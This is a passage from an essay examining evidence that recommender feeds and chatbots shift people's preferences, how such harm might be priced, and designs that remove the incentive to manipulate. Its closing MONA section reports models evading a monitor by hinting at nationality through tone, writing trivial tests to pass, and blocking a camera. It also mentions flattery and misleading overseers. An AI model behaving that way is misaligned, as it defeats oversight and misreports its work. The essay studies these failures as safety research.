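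The two groups moved by about the same amount, although one saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and the other only 23 per cent more. The more likely explanation is that the estimates are imprecise, because the plausible range runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points for the first group and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the second. It is also possible that a few extra hostile posts have a large effect.

A six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues on three platforms is some evidence that such effects are real. Its five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points. Two rankings had a significant effect on their own: one that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and one that added reliable news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy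 for opponents or support for political violence.

Both teams express their results in years. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point reduction reverses two and a half years of growth. The effect sounds large in years only because the yearly growth is small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.027 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with one of the new rankings would be less hostile than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the rankings had no effect.

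### Switching an algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give the best reason to be careful with the Meta results. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested what happens both when people lose the algorithm and when they first get it.

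People who lost the algorithmic feed did not change their political attitudes. Those who gained it moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, 41 per cent of them had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, against 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had switched would be the more conservative about 53 per cent of the time, by the same bell-curve measure as before. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved.

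The asymmetry probably arises because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. At the end of the experiment, 11.7 per cent of those who got the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who didn't. The share of posts from conservative accounts was also 9 percentage points higher in the first group's chronological feeds. Someone who has used the algorithm for years still follows those accounts when it is removed, so a null result may mean only that the change has already happened. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture.

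The result supports the view that feeds influence people, but not in the way Russell describes. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts to everyone, and some people became more conservative. They did not become more hostile to the other side or more attached to their own party. The experiment did not test whether they became easier to predict, or whether the change helped the algorithm meet its objective. A newspaper with a political slant could have the same effect on its readers without any optimisation.

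### Behaviour, attitudes and wants

| Experiment | People and length | Behaviour | Beliefs and attitudes | Nearest measure of what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | 8 million, one month | 35% less time | No detectable change | Proportion of toxic posts shared |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Over 20,000, three months | Fewer like-minded posts seen | No detectable change | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883, about 23 minutes | 6 to 12 points more same-side videos | At most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Choice of videos, from different menus |
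| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, ten days | No significant change | 2 to 2.5 points of warmth out of 100 | Warmth towards opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | Under 0.4 minutes a day | 1.5 points out of 100 | Warmth towards both parties |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, seven weeks | More conservative accounts followed | 0.12 standard deviations | Policy priorities, 0.11 standard deviations |

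The last column is the weakest. Under Franklin and colleagues' definition, a preference is anything that gives rise to liking or disliking, so warmth towards a party counts, as does wanting the government to deal with immigration before health care. But Russell's argument is about tastes for *content*. It requires that a feed make Ruth want different videos, and that her new wants earn the recommender more than her old ones did.

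To test this, researchers would need to assign people to different feeds for some months, then offer everybody the same menu and compare what they pick. If the groups still choose differently after researchers tell them about every channel on the menu, the difference is more likely to be one of taste than of information. Researchers would also check whether one group's choices had become easier to predict. None of the experiments in the table did this, so they neither confirm nor refute the central claim about preferences.

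### Weeks and years

Defenders of Russell's view can reply to any null result that the experiment was too short. Suppose a feed moves some attitude by 0.002 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the change is 0.014, which an experiment with a few thousand people would miss. After five years it is 0.52, which is large. But if a tenth of the accumulated change fades each week, as people forget things and talk to their friends, the total never exceeds 0.002 / 0.1, or 0.02. The seven-week experiment would miss the change in either case, so its null result can't show whether the long-run effect is large or small.

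So weeks cannot settle what happens over years, but the reply becomes an excuse if its defenders never say what would count against them. The version without fading makes a definite prediction of 0.104 standard deviations after one year. For outcomes in standard deviations, the earlier formula becomes n = 16/δ², so about 1,500 people in each group would be enough to detect it. A platform could run that test easily by keeping a few thousand new users on an unranked feed. Even a short experiment can do it if it is large enough, since the 0.014 at seven weeks would show up with about 82,000 people in each group, and Kalra's experiment had millions. (Surveying that many people is expensive, but logging what they choose from a common menu is not.)

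If effects accumulate, they should also keep growing during an experiment. Stray and colleagues suspect the effects in their experiment had levelled off by six months, because industry experience suggests users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. If a longer trial confirmed this, it would count against slow accumulation, at least for hostility between parties.

Researchers have measured slow media effects before. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. That is enough to decide a close election, but far from transforming the people who watched.

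### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change people's minds on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. A single conversation of several minutes typically moved agreement by around 10 points out of 100, clearly more than reading a short written argument. Roughly two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to half, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

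These effects are several times larger than anything in the feed experiments, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, paid people to take part and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. They measured agreement with a political statement, which is usually closer to a belief than to a preference. The experiments show what chatbots can do when instructed to persuade, but leave open how chatbots trained on approval affect people without such an instruction.

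A study of flattery bears more directly on that question. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. After one conversation, those with the flattering model were about a quarter more convinced that they had been right and about a tenth less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained on their ratings would reinforce the flattery, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. Wanting to use the model again is closer to a new preference than most of what the feed experiments measured, but participants only stated that intention, minutes after the conversation, and people already like agreement.

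Evidence on dependence is thinner. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to voice or text and to a type of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show the average effect of four weeks of use.

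### Russell's political claims

In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that the consequences of content-selection algorithms include the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracies and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. The experiments support a much smaller claim. Ranking has a large effect on how long people stay and what they see. Over periods of up to six months, changing the ranking has moved political attitudes by 0 to about 0.12 standard deviations, in a direction that depended on what the ranking promoted. None of these studies found that a deployed feed made its users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable.

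The longer history does not fit the stronger claims well either. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for about four decades, and began rising well before any platform ranked a feed. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve wealthy democracies and found that it had risen fastest in the United States and had fallen in several others, including Germany and Sweden, where people also use social media. In earlier work they found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. Feeds may still have added to the trend.

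An average can also hide large effects on a few people. An average shift of 0.027 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2 per cent of people moved by 1.35 and nobody else moved. The second pattern would resemble the case of the chatbot that learned to exploit only its most gullible users. Exposure can be highly concentrated too, as with the nine people who did most of the extremist viewing on YouTube. Most of these experiments were too small to detect such a group. Kalra's was large enough, and the heaviest viewers of toxic posts responded to losing them by spending less time on the platform and looking for such posts themselves.

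## Can the harm be measured and given a price?

The field experiments report their results in standard deviations and points on a warmth scale. A tax has to be set in dollars, and the second step of Russell's argument is that nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm. Air pollution is a useful comparison because governments do put a price on it.

### From a tonne of soot to a dollar

Suppose a power station emits 1,000 tonnes of fine particles a year. Monitors and weather models show that this adds 0.1 micrograms to each cubic metre of air over a city of a million people. Everyone breathes much the same air, so the concentration gives the dose. Large American studies that followed adults for many years found death rates about 6 per cent higher for every extra 10 micrograms, so 0.1 micrograms adds 0.06 per cent. If the city has 8,000 deaths a year, that is 4.8 more deaths a year.

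American agencies value preventing one death at over $10 million, a figure that comes largely from wages. If workers take on an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying each year for $1,000 more in pay, then 10,000 of them together accept $10 million for one expected death. At that value, the power station does about $48 million of damage a year, or $48,000 a tonne.

| Step | Air pollutant | Preference shift |
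|---|---|---|
| Emission | Tonnes from a chimney | No agreed unit |
| Concentration | Readings from monitors anyone can install | A different feed for each person, recorded by the platform |
| Dose | Air breathed | Videos watched, plus whatever friends pass on |
| Illness | More deaths than in cleaner air | Wants that differ from those the person would otherwise have had |
| Money | Payments people accept for small risks | Payments that depend on the wants that changed |

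The first difficulty is choosing a unit. Two tonnes of the same particle from the same chimney do about the same damage, but an hour of video may change one viewer and leave another unchanged. The tax proposals count minutes, likes and notifications, which measure use rather than harm. The natural unit would be something like the "shifting item" in the click example. But while soot can be counted before anyone measures the harm it does, nobody can tell which items are shifting items until they have measured the items' effects on people.

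An outsider can measure pollution by putting a monitor on a roof. The closest equivalent for a feed is a browser extension, which misses what people see on their phones, while the platform has the full record.

Users also affect one another, so a new ranking can change the attitudes of people in the comparison group. Suppose the ranking moves a person's attitude by 1 unit if it is used for her own feed, and by up to 0.5 more in proportion to the share of her friends who have it. If a random half of users get the ranking, their attitudes move by 1.25 on average, and those of the other half move by 0.25. The measured difference is 1, but giving the ranking to everyone would move attitudes by 1.5.

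Researchers can avoid this by comparing whole communities. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to a health survey before and after it reached each college. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Such a clean comparison is hard to repeat now that nearly everyone is online.

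Air pollution also has slow and scattered effects. Particles kill over decades, and no doctor can say which deaths they caused. Researchers can still estimate the harm because every death is registered, but there is no such record of what people want. Even a careful survey has to separate new wants from new beliefs, and Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* that philosophers can still debate whether our most basic preferences ever change or only our information about the world does.

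Finally, Ruth opens the app herself, whereas the people downwind of the power station did not choose the soot. Economists normally take a choice like hers as evidence that the app is worth more to her than whatever else she could be doing. A regulator has to explain why her choice is a poor guide to what the app is worth to her before it can count any harm.

### One change, two signs

Better measurement tools could fix much of this chain. The last link is harder to fix because changing people's preferences also changes the standard for judging the result.

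Let u₀ be Ruth's preferences in January and u₁ her preferences in June, after the feed has given her a taste for gossip. Outcome A is a month of varied viewing and outcome B a month of mostly gossip. Each figure below is what that month is worth to her.

| | A: varied viewing | B: mostly gossip |
|---|---|---|
| By u₀ (January) | $10 | $2 |
| By u₁ (June) | $3 | $12 |

The effect of moving her from A to B is

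u₀(B) − u₀(A) = 2 − 10 = −$8 by her January preferences,

u₁(B) − u₁(A) = 12 − 3 = +$9 by her June preferences.

The first measure implies a Pigouvian tax of $8 a month on the service, and the second implies a subsidy of $9 a month. Interviewing Ruth at greater length would make both figures more precise but would not resolve the disagreement between them.

One compromise is to let each self judge the life she actually leads, but this assumes that a dollar's worth of satisfaction means the same to both selves. In January she had A and valued it at $10, and in June she has B and values it at $12, so she seems to be $2 better off. The compromise also counts any change that makes her easier to please as a benefit, and Russell fears that a recommender will learn to make such changes. The choice of which preferences to judge by can make a large difference in simulations too. In one, the same policy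 scores 7.49 by users' current preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, formalises the problem. In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, one reward function scores every action. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the system's actions change it. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same action can have several scores at once.

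In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates this at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has become a believer. Showing them five times in a row totals −500 by his initial preferences and +500 by his final ones. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that moment, the total is −100 + 4 × 100, or +300. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

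They also point out that a different story could have the same scores. Suppose the action is taking Bob for a run, which he hates until he becomes a runner. Most people would now side with the later Bob, so the scores alone aren't enough to decide which Bob to believe. Whoever sets the price also has to judge conspiracy theories and running, or how each change came about.

### What economists learned from advertising

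Economists have met the same difficulty with advertising that changes tastes. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) model a seller who can persuade each customer separately. If advertising raises what a product is worth to a customer from v₀ to v₁, and she buys at price p, her gain is v₀ − p by her original valuation and v₁ − p by her new one. The first measure fits the view that advertising manipulates people, and the second fits the view that advertising is itself a good that makes the product more enjoyable.

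In their main example, customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without advertising, the seller charges 0.5 and buyers gain 0.125 in total. When persuasion costs more the further it moves someone, the seller profits most by charging about 0.82. Solving the example shows that the seller persuades everyone who started between 0.18 and 0.82, raising each of their valuations to exactly the price. Buyers as a group then lose 0.19 measured by their original valuations, but gain 0.016 measured by their new ones. The persuaded customers break even by the new measure, so the whole gain goes to those who already valued the product above 0.82.

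Sometimes it doesn't matter whether welfare is judged by people's tastes before or after those tastes were changed. Dixit and Norman (1978) argued in *Advertising and Welfare* that firms do too much taste-changing advertising even by the tastes that result from it. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single firm whose advertising raises its price. Suppose it sells 1,000 units, each for $5 more than it costs to make, and another $150 of advertising would let it charge 10 cents more and sell 10 more units. The firm just breaks even, since 100 + 50 − 150 = 0. But the $100 from the higher price is paid by people who were buying anyway, so society gains only the $50 on the extra units, which is $100 less than the advertising cost. The original buyers may like the product more than they did, but this doesn't count as a gain, because by any one fixed set of tastes the product is worth the same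 to them before and after the advertising.

Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, replied that Dixit and Norman's argument fails once there is more than one consumer. Advertising can bring the product to the people who value it most under the new tastes, and they may not be the people who were buying it before. Dixit and Norman had left out that gain. Their result also requires the price to rise. Most feeds are free, so the nearest equivalent to a price rise would be a service that makes itself more compelling and then shows more advertisements per hour.

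### Whose preferences should count

If a regulator judged harm only by what people wanted before they used a product, the product could not have tampered with the standard, but any learning that changed their preferences would count as harm. For example, if Ruth disliked opera in January and loved it by June, the change would count as damage. A system can also harm people by following their initial preferences faithfully. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his initial preferences, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

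Judging by final preferences respects what people have learned. Companies judge this way when they survey their current users. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the same standard for government "nudges". Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge passes if the people it steered would, on reflection, think themselves better off. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why the test fails when a nudge changes values. He imagines a government that nudges a childless man into adopting a child, though he would prefer not to have one. The man then loves the child and is glad of the nudge, as anyone could have predicted, so the nudge passes. A feed that produced Russell's contented extremists would pass in the same way.

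Asking people both before and after can also miss the harm, as a counterexample from Pettigrew shows. Someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so he would approve of a nudge towards adopting both times, yet it takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12.

A third standard is what the person would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues use it when they define influence as a departure from how preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. For a feed, someone has to define "nothing". Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, report that earlier work used a random selection of items as the baseline, for convenience. They object that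 any such baseline treats welcome changes as suspect, because some users are glad that a recommender changed their tastes. Preferences that develop without the system aren't always good ones either. And if two platforms would each have narrowed Ruth's tastes, each can truthfully say that she would have ended up the same without it, so the harm attributed to each is zero.

Ashton and Franklin would use meta-preferences instead. By that standard, a recommender that gave someone a new guilty pleasure would be changing her against her will. They suggest telling people how a recommendation is likely to change them and asking for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. They think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but concede that a recommender might target those too.

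*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) takes the objections further. Meta-preferences often change along with preferences. For example, people who come to love being parents usually come to approve of loving it. We could then appeal to their preferences about their meta-preferences, but those may have changed too, and so on without end. It is also unclear why a meta-preference should override the preference it conflicts with. Someone who watches talent shows and wishes he preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by taking up Handel, but he could equally decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it.

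Measures such as sleep, depression or test results do not rely on people's preferences. A doctor can compare Ruth's sleep in January and June without asking what she thinks of gossip. But if she sleeps well in both months, the comparison shows no harm and misses the change in her preferences, which is what Russell's argument is about. Asking people how happy they are does not solve this problem. In a laboratory experiment and in surveys on major economic decisions, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, found that happiness and satisfaction do not capture everything that matters to people's welfare. They found that choices are misleading too, because what people prefer depends on the options in front of them.

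### Averaging the selves, or asking for unanimity

Pettigrew's own solution is to give every self a vote. He compares a person to a corporation whose chief executive changes over time, and holds that whoever is in charge should act for all the others, past and future. The value of a life is then a weighted average of how it looks to the selves who live it. In Ruth's case, if w is the weight on her January self, the move to gossip is worth

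w × u₀(B) + (1 − w) × u₁(B) = 2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w,

while staying as she was is worth 10 whatever the weights, since her preferences would not have changed. The move is a loss if w is above 0.2 and a gain if it is below. With three-quarters of the weight on January it costs her $5.50, and with a tenth it benefits her by $1.

This replaces a choice between two answers with a range of possible weights, and somebody has to choose the weights. Pettigrew thinks we owe each self some weight unless its values are abhorrent, and owe more to a self who made sacrifices for us. Beyond that, he allows people to favour the selves they feel closest to. He acknowledges that outsiders would find the weights hard to discover, and that many people have never settled on any. Pension policy already faces this problem, because whether to nudge someone into saving depends on how much she cares about herself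 at seventy. A tax on a feed would need a single set of weights for millions of users.

A related theory starts from the person's own decisions. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people choose the worldview through which they will judge their experiences. How readily someone does this depends on "mindset flexibility", the relative weight she puts on the worldview she expects to have rather than the one she has now. In the version that Bernheim and colleagues use for their proofs, a person with weight λ on her current worldview would adopt the taste for gossip if

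λ × u₀(B) + (1 − λ) × u₁(B) > u₀(A).

With Ruth's numbers, this again holds when λ is below 0.2. So a change of taste need not be an injury, since people sometimes change their tastes on purpose. A regulator could use the theory to ask whether Ruth would have chosen this change, with her own λ, if someone had offered it to her openly. She got no such offer from the feed, and six months later she may answer with a different λ.

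A stricter approach requires agreement instead of using weights. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every set of preferences the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but in many of their examples doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, apply a similar test to inconsistent choices, counting one option as clearly better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. Ruth chooses varied viewing in January and gossip in June, so their test ranks neither above the other.

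Unanimity can also guide a tax, if the tax covers only what every self agrees is a loss. Suppose the feed also makes Ruth lose sleep, and she would put the damage at $6 a month by her January preferences and $2 by her June ones. A $2 charge would be too low by her January preferences but not too high by either set. No such figure exists for her new taste in videos, because the two sets of preferences don't agree that it is a loss.

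### The price of four weeks without Facebook

Several teams have tried to estimate the dollar value of social media. The best-known attempt is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow. Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, they asked 2,743 Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Participants had a reason to answer truthfully because a randomly drawn offer, not their own answer, would determine their payment. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. If the mean held for all 172 million American users, four weeks of Facebook would be worth about $31 billion to them.

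The team offered a random group $102 to deactivate Facebook and compared its members with others who would have accepted that sum but did not get the offer. Those who deactivated gained an hour a day and spent some of it on offline activities, including television and time with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less polarised on political issues. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and about 80 per cent agreed that the break had been good for them. After the experiment, they still used Facebook about 23 per cent less. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations.

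People who asked for money to leave Facebook were, on average, slightly happier without it. Taken at face value, the payments imply that Facebook was worth $100 to the median user, while the survey answers imply a negative value. This could happen without any change in preferences. People may misjudge what life without Facebook is like, or value things that a well-being survey leaves out, such as keeping up with the news. The well-being results also exclude everyone who wanted more than $102 to leave, and those people might have missed Facebook more.

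### How much use is addiction

Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song quantified a narrower harm in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They used an app to track phone use among about 2,000 Americans, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up about two and a half hours of the average participant's day. One group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In a separate randomisation, the researchers gave some participants a tool to limit their own future use.

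The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after they ended, use was still 19 minutes a day lower, about a third of that effect, which is a sign of habit. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, although nobody was paid to set any. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to set limits, so the team took this as evidence that participants were using their phones more than they wanted to. The team estimated, from a model fitted to these results, that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or about 48 minutes a day.

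A rough calculation turns this into a price. If a charge of $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day, then a charge of about $2.10 would cut it by 48 minutes, assuming the reduction is proportional to the charge. Someone who still used these apps for the remaining hour and three-quarters a day would owe more than $100 a month, compared with the 50 cents Chicago charges. A permanent charge could probably be lower, because habits would also fade, but even a quarter of that amount would be far more than any existing tax.

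The estimate covers an internality, a cost people impose on themselves, and measures it against an assumed standard. The model treats what people want in advance as their real preference and momentary temptation as a mistake. That is reasonable for someone who sets a limit on her own phone use. It would not help with Ruth's taste for gossip, because by June she wants the gossip in advance too and would set no limit.

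### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth showed another weakness of willingness to accept in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a value on four weeks of TikTok or Instagram, first if everyone else stayed on the platform and then if the other students at their university deactivated their accounts too.

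| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment offered for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $59 to the average user, but compared with a campus where nobody has it, it is worth minus $28. The $87 difference is the implied cost of being the only one without it. Much of the product's apparent value is therefore the cost of being left out, which the product itself creates. The team estimated that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if nobody on campus had the app.

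The exact amounts may be unreliable because they are students' forecasts about four weeks they have never experienced. But the finding doesn't depend on anybody's tastes changing, and it shows regulators a loss that users recognise while still using the product, which the theory of changing selves could not do.

### Why the payment is part of the problem

Economists value a river by asking people how much they would accept for its loss, and the river does not influence their answers. A social media service does, in several ways. Habit raises the amount people ask for. After four weeks away, participants in the Facebook experiment lowered the payment they wanted for a further break by up to 14 per cent. The campus study found that other people's membership also raises the amount, and so does already having an account. In a national survey, Sunstein found that people demanded far more to give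 up social media than they would pay to use it, a gap much wider than for most goods.

A feed would also look more valuable the more thoroughly it changed its users' tastes. In January, before the change, Ruth would have wanted $8 to agree to it. In June, she would want $9 a month to go back to varied viewing. Researchers who asked her in June would record the change as a $9 benefit. They could ask for the January figure in advance, but few people could say how much they would want to be paid to have their tastes changed.

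The power station doesn't cause this problem, because the extra pay workers demand for risky work depends on how much they want to stay alive, and breathing soot doesn't weaken that desire.

### The reply from carbon

Supporters of a tax can answer that pollution once looked just as hard to price. In 1918 an inquiry compared the cost of washing clothes in Manchester and in Harrogate, a spa town with clean air, and put the damage from Manchester's smoke at about £290,000 a year. Pigou cited the figure in *The Economics of Welfare*. The estimate left out the damage to people's lungs, which was surely the larger part, but it was still more useful than a price of zero.

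The modern figures are also disputed. Critics of the value of a life object that it relies on workers who may not know their risks or may have no better job to go to. Estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, have changed even more. The first Trump administration used figures between $1 and $7 a tonne, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency settled on about $190. Part of the difference was scientific, but much of it came from whether to count harm outside the United States and how heavily to discount the future. The discount rate depends partly on how much a government thinks future generations matter, which measuring the atmosphere can't settle. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and just over $1 at 7 per cent.

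Governments still tax carbon, at rates from about $2 a tonne in Japan to more than $100 in Sweden. So disagreement over principle doesn't by itself rule out a price, and Russell's second step is too strong if it means that a tax requires an agreed figure.

But disputes over carbon are nearly always about the size of the damage, so someone who puts it at $190 and someone who puts it at $5 can both support a tax of $5. For a pure change of taste, one defensible measure implies a tax and another implies a subsidy, and a cautious rate in between is no better justified than zero. The argument from carbon works where the measures agree on the sign, as they may for lost sleep, for use that people try to limit, and for services whose users would pay to be rid of them.

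### What better data could settle

Money and access would be enough to close some of the gaps in the chain. Platforms could introduce a new ranking in some cities before others, so that friends mostly share the same feed, and compare the cities for years. Regulators could require platforms to hand over exposure records that outsiders cannot collect. Researchers could run the common-menu test that the feed experiments left out. They could also ask new users, before the first video plays, what they want and how they would feel about wanting something else. Researchers cannot recover that record later, and without it they have no u₀ for comparison.

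Someone has to choose the other baselines before data can fill them in. Even if researchers knew u₀ and u₁ perfectly, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each. This is like deciding how much to discount the future, except that here the decision can determine whether a change counts as a harm or a benefit.

This also limits how far the difficulty of measurement supports Russell's conclusion. If the size of the harm is the only reason to act, a regulator who cannot tell whether a change of taste is a loss has no more reason to ban it than to tax it. A ban needs a different reason, such as people's objection to being changed covertly for someone else's profit, whatever the result. The law already protects some interests in this way. For example, opening other people's letters is an offence whether or not the letters contain anything worth hiding.

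## Can a system learn from people without gaining from changing them?

Nobody has to put a value on a change of taste if the system that might cause it gains nothing by it. If engineers can build such a system, the last step of Russell's argument fails, because a ban on reinforcement learning would also forbid harmless versions of it. Researchers have proposed several designs, and the click example is a useful test of them. In that example, a broad user clicks on 50 per cent of suitable items and a narrow one on 80 per cent, while a shifting item earns 0.3 clicks and narrows a broad user a fifth of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, narrowing a broad user earns about 6.2 discounted clicks, compared with 5 for serving her present tastes.

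### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to ignore later rewards. At γ = 0 the recommender serves her present tastes, as does a supervised ranker that predicts only the next click. A hard cut-off also works if it comes early enough. Suppose the system counts clicks on the next four items equally and ignores everything after that. Showing one item that shifts her tastes loses 0.2 clicks now and gains 0.2 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.18 over the other three. With a cut-off at five items the gain is 0.24, which exceeds the loss.

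Slow-moving tastes protect people only while horizons stay short. In the paper that introduced Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person can have two sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run, by any margin at all, a system with a long enough horizon will change her. The click example behaves in the same way. If a shifting item works with probability p, the switching point is

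γ = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3p),

which is below 1 however small p is.

Short horizons create a different problem, because a system that optimises only for today's clicks has no incentive to avoid clickbait, even though clickbait reduces users' trust in the service. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A short horizon also doesn't stop the system from recommending the lurid item, which gets the most immediate clicks.

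Retraining can bring the long horizon back, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If a company keeps whichever version of its feed earned more over a month, the horizon is a month, whatever the value of γ in the code. To avoid this, the company would have to swap users between versions or judge the versions only on immediate results, but then it would miss the slow damage that clickbait does.

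### Approval in advance

A myopic system can still carry out long plans if somebody else supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their version of this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary RL adds discounted later rewards to the immediate one, MONA maximises

r₀ + a₀,

where a₀ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person or another model, and gives the estimate without seeing what happens next. The system can therefore learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

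The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In one, a Gemini model first rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalising any mention of it. The model then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer and cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher's finances needed "careful consideration". The monitor caught almost none of this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

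In another setting, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary RL led it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for bad code. Training with MONA produced lower rewards but better code, as judged by separate tests. The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent pushed a box into a hole and could block the camera that was supposed to end the game. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to block the camera and score twice.

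All three settings resemble the click example because an early action changes the reward for later ones. If a feed used MONA, an overseer would rate items by whether they are likely to do Ruth good, before anyone knows what she will click on next month. The system would then show a shifting item only if the overseer rated it at least 0.2 clicks higher than an ordinary one.

A company would be tempted to calculate the approval from its logs, since it has billions of recorded outcomes and few overseers. That undoes the method. When the DeepMind team based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality came back. In the click example, a score fitted to what past users clicked later would credit a shifting item with

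0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.54 clicks,

where 8 and 5 are the future values of a narrow and a broad user. That outweighs the 0.2 clicks it loses at once, so even a myopic system would show it.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would have found AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to Go experts but helped win the game. MONA cannot prevent faults that need only one step. The team's example is sycophancy, so MONA would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people. A system trained with MONA also still gains from misleading the overseer. In January 2025 the team advised developers to rely on monitoring for the systems of the time and to keep MONA for much more capable ones.

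### Penalising the shift

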